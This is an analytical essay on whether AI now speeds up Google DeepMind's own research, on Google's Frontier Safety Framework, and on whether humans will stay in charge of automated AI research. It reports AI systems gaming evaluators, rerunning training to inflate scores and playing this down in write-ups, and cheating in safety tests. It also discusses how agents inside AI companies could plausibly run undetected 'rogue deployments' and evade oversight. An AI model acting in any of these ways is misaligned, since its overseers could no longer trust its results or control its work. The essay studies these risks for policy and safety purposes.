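Both accounts are also biased, in opposite directions. If Google DeepMind found that it had crossed the acceleration level, it would have to add safeguards, so it has a reason to set a high bar for "significant". Kavukcuoglu has to justify nearly $205 billion of infrastructure spending in 2026, and Faisal reports that worries about this spending took about half a trillion dollars off Alphabet's market value in a single day in October. This gives Kavukcuoglu a strong reason to tell investors that AI is now building AI.

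The most likely explanation is that AI does a rapidly growing share of the work while the overall process runs at roughly its usual speed. If Kavukcuoglu meant that AI has already made the whole process much faster, then the October finding was either wrong or out of date almost immediately. Without a number, it is unclear which of these is true.

### What other laboratories and testers have measured

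Measurements from outside Google suggest that the October finding may not hold for long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 on METR's mostly software-based tasks, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

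If that continues, AI will soon be able to attempt most of the individual jobs in a research project. But a time horizon measures what a model can do, not how much faster a laboratory finishes its work. It is also based on a 50% success rate. A researcher who hands over three-day tasks at that rate has to find out which answers are wrong, and on open-ended work the checking may take as long as the task.

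OpenAI has published figures that come closer to measuring daily research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when researchers gave the company's agents tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

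These are real tasks, which is a great advantage over a benchmark. But researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and people learn what an agent is good at. The success rate could therefore rise because the agents improved or because researchers stopped asking for things that never worked. It could also understate the improvement if researchers gave better agents harder jobs. Like Google's code figures, the success rate covers only parts of research.

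*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model chooses experiments, which matters more to the overall pace of research. It gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same separate coding agent did the programming throughout. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with the computing power for experiments. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

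A gain of this kind bears directly on the bottleneck in experiments. If a laboratory needs fewer than half as many experiments to learn the same thing, it can learn more than twice as much with the same chips. That would help far more than a 1% saving in one kernel. But eight tasks are a small sample, and their experiments have to be small enough to run in a test. A company's most important choices concern its largest training runs, which it can make only a few times a year.

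None of the three is a measure of how fast Google DeepMind does research. But they make it plausible that a laboratory could soon speed up its research substantially, and harder to believe that the company could automate one component after another for years with no effect on its overall pace.

### A measurement that could settle it

The most obvious test is whether the amount of computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard is falling faster than it used to. Outsiders cannot measure this precisely enough, because published estimates of the present rate range from a threefold to a sixfold improvement each year. If the normal rate is threefold and AI made research 50% faster, the yearly improvement would be 3<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 5.2-fold, which is within that range. Google DeepMind has its own training records and could measure the trend much more precisely. It would still have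 to allow for changes in its staff and in the number of chips available for experiments, either of which could speed up research without any help from AI.

Kavukcuoglu's claim about causes needs a different test. The company could train some small models with its current method for Gemini and others with the same method minus every improvement that AI found. The difference in performance would show how much AI's discoveries contributed. But someone would first have to decide which improvements to credit to AI, which is difficult when people and AI work together on most code changes. The test also wouldn't show whether the researchers would have found the same improvements by themselves a month later.

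A controlled trial would deal with that problem. The company could set a target in advance for each of a list of research projects, such as reaching the same performance with 5% less training. It would randomly assign the projects to teams with the latest Gemini or teams with the previous generation, and give every team the same amount of computing. It would record how many days each team took and confirm the improvements on a larger model. Comparing two generations of AI is fairer than taking AI away from one group, because few engineers at the company still work without it.

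Showing whether the gains build on each other would require repeating the trial with each generation of Gemini. Suppose teams take 100 days on average with one generation and 80 with the next. Research has become 25% faster. If the generation after that brings the average down to 64 days, research is 25% faster again, and the gains are compounding. If the average only falls to 78, AI is still helping, but the newest model has added much less than the one before it.

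Such a trial would have a significant drawback, since it would keep some of the company's researchers on an older model while the company races its rivals. But it would not need many researchers, and Google DeepMind already has both generations of the model, the projects and the chips. A published result would be far more informative than the share of code that AI writes.

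## Whether success on checkable problems carries over to open research

Nearly all of Google DeepMind's best results come from problems where a program can check the answer. AI research includes many such problems, such as making a kernel faster. But somebody also has to decide what is worth working on, what to try and what the results mean. If AI cannot learn to make these decisions, self-improvement will keep depending on people, however fast the rest of the work becomes.

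### How checkable AI research is

Optimists think AI research is close to a checkable problem because it consists largely of code, its experiments run on computers, and almost every experiment produces a number. Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI can already automate a major component of the work, since it writes the code and, increasingly, the tests. Sceptics reply that engineering was never the hard part. AI researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, though most of them thought that AI able to pass the engineering tests of the time would still speed up research significantly.

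Two examples in *An apple picking model for AI R&D* illustrate the argument. In January 2026, an AI method called TTT-Discover produced a version of a kernel used in AlphaFold that was over 15% better than the best human one. The engineers who had set the task thought its strategy was much like that of the best human entries, "but executed better". Muon, a training method that people invented in 2024, cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21%. It came from original research into a mathematical technique, not just better execution of a known strategy. Yet anyone could check Muon's value by timing a training run, so a good enough search might have found it too.

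Hassabis leans toward the sceptics. He has doubts about the natural sciences, where experiments are slow, and he said at Davos that proposing a theory is much harder than settling a conjecture and that today's AI may be missing one or two ingredients. A mathematician working on a conjecture already knows what to prove or disprove, but someone proposing a theory must decide which facts need explaining and which accepted ideas to give up, and no evaluator can score those choices until the theory makes predictions.

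His argument is stronger for physics than for AI research, where many advances have come from trying things and keeping what worked, without much theory.

### What people do in an AlphaEvolve project

Even in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check, people do a lot of work that an evaluator cannot. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes how a Google DeepMind team spent nine months developing an interface for AlphaEvolve with experts inside the company, then gave the system to 11 outside mathematicians for three months. The mathematicians were faculty members and senior researchers at American and European universities, and some rarely wrote code. After a 45-minute introduction, each worked on problems of their own choice. The team interviewed them after three or four weeks and studied their messages and the records of more than 2,300 experiments.

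The company's own experts took many months to learn what to ask for. They usually had a clear mathematical goal, but AlphaEvolve could interpret it in ways they had not expected, and they discovered the conditions they had left out only by looking at bad results. The team calls this "intentmaking", because people work out what they want while they use the system.

One of the outside mathematicians, for example, wanted to slice a set of edges with as few hyperplanes, or flat cuts, as possible. AlphaEvolve made little progress because the score didn't reflect whether it was getting closer. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges was the obvious remedy, but the mathematician warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. A team member then suggested a heavy penalty for each missed edge, so that AlphaEvolve could explore near misses while complete answers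 still scored higher. Finding a good score took knowledge of both the mathematics and AlphaEvolve.

A mathematician can now describe a problem in a sentence or two and have a coding agent draft the starting program and the evaluator. One participant said they would never have got anywhere if they'd had to write the code themselves. The drafts often needed correcting, though, and participants typically ran several short experiments before trusting a setup to run for days.

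The study is good evidence of what people do, but it gives weaker support to the claim that only people can do it, because the team did not test whether a stronger model could choose the scores by itself. The team also had an interest in showing that its interface was useful, and the mathematicians had as much computing as they wanted and could ask AlphaEvolve's developers for help.

### When programs exploit the evaluator

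An evaluator can also reward the wrong thing. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which reports on trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, describes a "cheating phenomenon". In the first problem it attempted, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The scoring program could only estimate the overlap, which is measured as the area under a curve. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing wildly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because of errors in the estimate.

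As a simpler, made-up example, suppose a program estimates the area under a curve by averaging its height at 100 evenly spaced points. If the curve has a very narrow spike of height 1 at each of those points and is 0 everywhere else, the program would calculate an average height of 1, even though the true area is close to zero. The team would now allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width, which rules out such narrow spikes.

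Some tricks were harder to foresee. One mathematician in the *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* study found that a program had created a new type of list and redefined its "length". An agent in the interface looks for known loopholes before an experiment starts, but new ones kept appearing.

Mathematicians can often spot such tricks because they know which scores are impossible. AI researchers seldom know how good a training method could be, so they could more easily mistake a false gain for a real one. If an automated system then used that method to train the next model, the mistake would carry over into it. This is a practical version of the evaluation problem that Genewein and colleagues describe in theory.

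### Rediscovering a training method

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Epoch AI asked each model to find a new method that beat a strong existing one, using 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

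Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it also made training much slower, and part of the improvement came from changes outside the task. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after accounting for both. Sol's small gain seems to have come from already published methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of many runs will look good even if the method doesn't help. If a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will typically score about 53. Both models noted in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only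 in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

Newer models did better, but they had an advantage. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it had very probably seen in training, and it did not credit the earlier work. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. No model matched the original result, even when given the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

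This result complicates the usual division between checkable and open problems, because the task did have a score. AlphaEvolve succeeds when it can test thousands of candidates. If one training run takes ten hours of computing, 3,000 hours allow only 300 tests, and chance affects every one of them. With so few tests, an agent has to choose its experiments well, and a score alone isn't enough to guide that choice.

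### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also removed the score. They took the main question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer matches the data it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing for experiments to write a paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

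The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature and done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing systems and running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers also noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. Before the test, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, so the engineering went much better than these experts had predicted.

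The agents ran into trouble when their first ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial data, then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

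The agents also received plenty of good criticism from the AI reviewers to whom they had to send their drafts. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance and raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never went back to look for a better idea.

That result may encourage optimists. If AI can judge research better than it can do it, a company could use the judgments as a reward in training, which would make open research somewhat more like a checkable problem. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

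Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Six days is also much less time than the original authors had. The team's leaders are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and they acknowledge this as a possible bias. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and found most of the same problems, although Sol spent its budget in two days instead of leaving it unspent. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models.

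Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by their agents to inflate the results. The agents dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The findings may differ because Epoch AI gave its agents a number to raise.

### The evidence for the optimists

AI systems have passed one kind of open-ended test. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which came up with an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major AI conference. However, the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that the developers entered three papers. If each paper had an average chance of acceptance, there was a 97% chance that at least one would pass.

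The proofs of autumn 2026 are much stronger evidence. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. This makes it hard to argue that AI only recombines known ideas. But people had posed the question, and a computer could check the answer, so the proof does not contradict what Hassabis said about theories.

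METR has also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, though they still fall short on ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and the gap could grow even as AI gets better at both kinds of task. All three also worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, so they are partly interpreting the same evidence.

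The gap between checkable problems and open research may matter less for the speed of research than for whether it can proceed without people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic from November. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But people still set the priorities at AI companies and judge which results to pursue, according to the British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of the same month.

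### What would count as crossing the gap

A convincing test would give an agent only a broad goal, such as reaching the same performance with less training, and let it choose the research question. The agent's method would have to be new, not one the model could have read about. Experts would compare its work with human teams' work without knowing which was which, and another group would repeat the main result on a larger model. The organisers would also have to publish every attempt, because one success in three attempts is much stronger evidence of ability than one in three hundred.

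Agents would then have to do about as well as good researchers on perhaps twenty such projects, including some where the first idea fails. They would need to notice the failure, report it accurately and find something better to try. Google DeepMind could run an easier version of this test now by giving Gemini the questions behind the company's unpublished research and asking the people who did that research to grade the answers.

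## Whether humans will stay in charge of the loop

People at AI companies still choose the research questions and judge the results, partly because AI does both badly. If AI gets better at these jobs, companies will be able to choose whether to keep people involved, and keeping them may be expensive. Kavukcuoglu has said that Google will never completely give up human oversight of self-improvement. The company's safety rules cover the dangers of automated AI research, but they do not include this promise or require a person to approve any step of the research.

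### What the safety rules require

The rules are in the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind last updated on 17 April 2026. Its two critical capability levels for AI research concern models that have made AI progress substantially faster (acceleration) and models that can replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost (automation). Google expects the two abilities to appear together, but tracks them separately because either alone could increase some of the risks. It calls the scenarios it has in mind, such as AI progress too fast for people to oversee, "abstract, uncertain, and novel", so it has less experience to draw on than with, say, cyber attacks.

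The company uses early-warning tests for both levels, such as the research tasks it gave Gemini 3 Pro. If a model crosses the lower alert threshold, it might reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so the company prepares a response plan. This usually means adding safeguards, but if the company decides the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the threshold instead. The alert matters most for the acceleration level, because a model reaches that level only after it has already sped up AI progress.

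Once a model reaches a critical level, the company has to write a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the case before the company releases the model or uses it for high-risk work inside Google. The framework gives automating AI research as an example of such work, so the requirement would apply to a closed loop inside Google. Hassabis's proposed standards body could miss such a loop because it would test models before release.

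However, the company commits to a full assessment only before a model's first release outside Google, and by then the model may have helped with research for months. The company also doesn't have to explain in its safety case how people will stay in charge. The framework suggests safeguards such as monitoring the model, limiting what it can do and training it to behave well, so a safety case could rely mostly on other AI systems to monitor the model.

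The company also recommends a security level for each critical level, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. For acceleration it recommends level 3, which may include preventing any one employee from accessing the model alone. For automation it recommends level 4, which may add stronger data centre security and isolation of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. These measures guard against theft and against a model copying itself elsewhere, but they don't affect who directs the research.

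Google DeepMind chose the lower level for acceleration partly because it expects the speedup to come from whole systems built around a model. For example, a thief who stole only Gemini would not have AlphaEvolve's evaluators or its database of programs.

### How the rules have changed since 2024

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The first version covered AI research, autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. The second version covered deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. The third had a separate, exploratory set of levels for misaligned models, but no criteria for deciding when the risk from such models was acceptable.

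Version 3.1 combined misalignment with AI research and introduced a second kind of threshold, the tracked capability level. This level marks a risk of significant but not severe harm, so a model would probably reach it before reaching a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the change in a section it added to its blog post about the previous version.

The tracked level for loss of control concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if it understands its circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from internal use. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards, such as monitoring the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon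 assesses the model against this level as well as the critical ones.

The tracked level matters for human oversight because people can review an AI's work only if the AI isn't hiding something from them. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the earlier threshold but calls its definition "notably vague" because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. The team member also objects that the framework does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

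### Which duties are firm

The company commits itself more firmly to some duties than to others:

| Duty | How firm it is |
|---|---|
| Assess a new frontier model before its first release outside Google | Firm, except for small releases that the company considers low-risk |
| Write a safety case before releasing a model at a critical level or using it for high-risk work inside Google | Firm |
| Protect such a model at security level 3 or 4 | Recommended, but the company may decide that less is adequate |
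| Tell a government about a serious risk that the company has not dealt with | An aim |
| Involve outside experts | As needed |

Even the firm duties depend on the company's word, because it can rewrite the framework, which it promises to review at least once a year.

Security depends most on what other developers do. Google may accept a lower security level than it recommends if its protection matches what others give to similar models. It also stresses that the whole field must adopt level 4, because strong security at one company does little good if a thief can steal an equally capable model from another. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies, but a published policy does not guarantee equal security.

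Google's rules for safety cases give less weight to what rivals do when the risk comes from AI research than when it comes from misuse. For misuse such as cyber attacks, Google can argue that releasing a model adds little risk if a rival already offers an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. The list of factors for AI research leaves this one out. The list contains only examples, but the omission would make it harder for Google to justify weaker oversight of a model at a critical level just because a rival had dropped its own oversight.

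Developers now also have some legal obligations under the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet them, whereas Google appears to rely on its existing framework. METR (2025) based a sample framework mainly on the European code of practice and partly on SB 53, but warned that the sample might not fully comply. Safety frameworks are therefore no longer purely voluntary, though Google chose its own capability levels.

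### The missing Gemini 2.5 Pro report

The best-known reason to doubt the company's promises is the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies promised to publish a report, including safety test results, on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, despite this promise and related commitments through the G7 and at an AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that a report was "forthcoming".

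Google then published a short model card, a summary of how a model works and how it did in tests. Fortune quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Dataconomy quoted two more critics. Peter Wildeford said the card came weeks after the launch and contained so little information that it was impossible to verify Google's safety commitments. Thomas Woodside pointed out that Google had last reported on tests for dangerous capabilities in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Later in 2025, British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its commitments.

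Google's defence was that it publishes one detailed technical report for each family of models, and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available (*Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, 2025). By that rule the report was not late, because the model was still a preview. But the public could already use the preview, and the White House promise was about public releases. A company that decides when its model counts as fully released can put off its safety report without breaking its own rule.

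Outsiders noticed that the report was missing because the model was already public, but they would have no similar way to notice if Google reduced human review inside its laboratory.

### Faster releases and a fuller report

Google handled Gemini 4 Argon much better. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google announced the model on 30 September 2026 but withheld it from the public. Google released it generally on 13 October, the same day as Dragan and Popa's introduction to the safety work. The safety report is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on outside testing for chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation. However, the overall assessment of AI research takes up only about five pages. It contains a threat model and two of Google DeepMind's own findings, but no section on outside testing.

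In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a stronger model fifteen days after Argon's general release. The new model was particularly good at cybersecurity and long tasks. Google again limited access, this time to people who defend computer systems. In *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, Constantin (2026) reported that Google said Carbon showed "the pace at which we’re pushing the frontier forward".

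Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a public list whose latest entry is from 5 November, includes Argon but not Carbon. Carbon's absence does not prove that the company skipped any tests, and the framework may not have required a full assessment. The framework exempts small, low-risk releases, and it requires a new assessment for a later version of a model only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the case for the earlier one. These exceptions matter more when releases come quickly, and Google released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) within seven weeks of announcing the first. The expert who criticised the Gemini 2.5 Pro card had warned that versions specialised for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the model they come from.

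Outside testers can sometimes keep up with new models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, lists results for Gemini 4 Neon under 18 November, the model's release date. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that Neon cheated in 8% of runs across 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. But Gray Swan can test only how a model behaves, not how much freedom the model has in Google's own research.

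We can learn little about that from the limited releases either. They kept powerful hacking tools from the public, but Google's researchers could still use the same models to help build the next ones. Kavukcuoglu called being at the frontier "priority zero", which is not reassuring, though as a chief executive talking to a newspaper about competition, he may not have meant to rank it above safety.

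### Why a lone promise is unstable

Competition may lead a company to drop human oversight even if it sincerely promised to keep it. Suppose each round of AI research takes 8 days of automated work and 2 days of human review. A company that skips the review finishes in 8 days instead of 10, which makes it 25% faster. If better AI then cuts the automated work to 1 day and the review still takes 2, skipping it makes the company three times as fast.

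In general, if the automated work takes *w* days and the review takes *r* days, skipping the review multiplies the company's speed by

1 + *r*/*w*.

This number grows as AI gets faster, so the prisoners' dilemma that Hassabis described gets worse over time. A company that keeps reviewing falls further behind with every round if its rivals have stopped. It cannot see whether they have, so it might stop on suspicion alone. It could keep its promise for years and then break it when the loop was running fastest and people most needed to watch it.

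But the review also saves time by catching mistakes. Suppose that an uncaught mistake wastes 30 days of later work, and that AI makes such a mistake in 8% of rounds. Neon cheated at that rate in Gray Swan's tests, though those tests did not measure research mistakes. If human review would catch every mistake, skipping it would save 2 days per round but waste an average of 2.4, so even a company that cared only about speed would keep the review. If the rate fell to 4%, skipping the review would waste an average of only 1.2 days, and the company would save time by doing so.

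So self-interest protects human review only while AI is fairly unreliable. A company acting out of self-interest would also consider only its own losses, but if a model with bad goals helped to build a more powerful one, the harm could reach far beyond the company.

Another way to keep people involved is to speed up their work. They could check a random sample of results, or have a second AI system flag suspicious ones. The DeepMind Institute argues for keeping AI reasoning readable. This may also help reviewers, who could spot a problem sooner by following a model's steps than by seeing only the result, but only if the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

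Google DeepMind largely agrees with this argument. The company writes in the framework that some safeguards will protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection, and Hassabis wants a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown. Its position answers the charge that the company ignores the problem, but makes the promise less reassuring, because it explains why the company might not keep that promise if other developers don't do the same.

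An agreement between rival AI companies would help more. Two days before Google announced Argon, President Trump gathered AI executives to sign a joint safety agreement, according to *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור* (גינזבורג, 2026). Such an agreement would protect human review only if it covered research inside the companies as well as the models they release.

### What would make the promise checkable

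Google could start by publishing measures of human involvement with every major model. It has already reported how often code changes needed a person's help. Measuring human involvement in decisions would be more useful than measuring it in code. For example, Google could report the share of experimental computing power that agents use without a person approving the experiment. It could set a limit on this share and promise to announce any increase in advance. It could also publish its alert thresholds for AI research and explain any change to them.

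A count of approvals would not be enough to show that humans are overseeing the AI, because people can approve work they haven't understood. If reviewers accept 99% of an AI's proposals, the proposals may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped reading them. The company could find out by secretly adding faulty proposals. Reviewers who catch 90 out of 100 are checking the work properly, but if they catch only 10, human oversight is mostly nominal.

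Someone outside the company would still have to check the figures, and there is a precedent for outside review. In early 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. The companies' need for secrecy did not prevent a useful assessment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the published version leaves out nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

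A regular audit of this kind could also make the promise more stable. If the same auditor visited all the leading laboratories, each could learn, without seeing its rivals' research, whether they still reviewed their AI's work. But METR cannot force anyone to take part, and a company that had quietly stopped reviewing would have the most reason to refuse.
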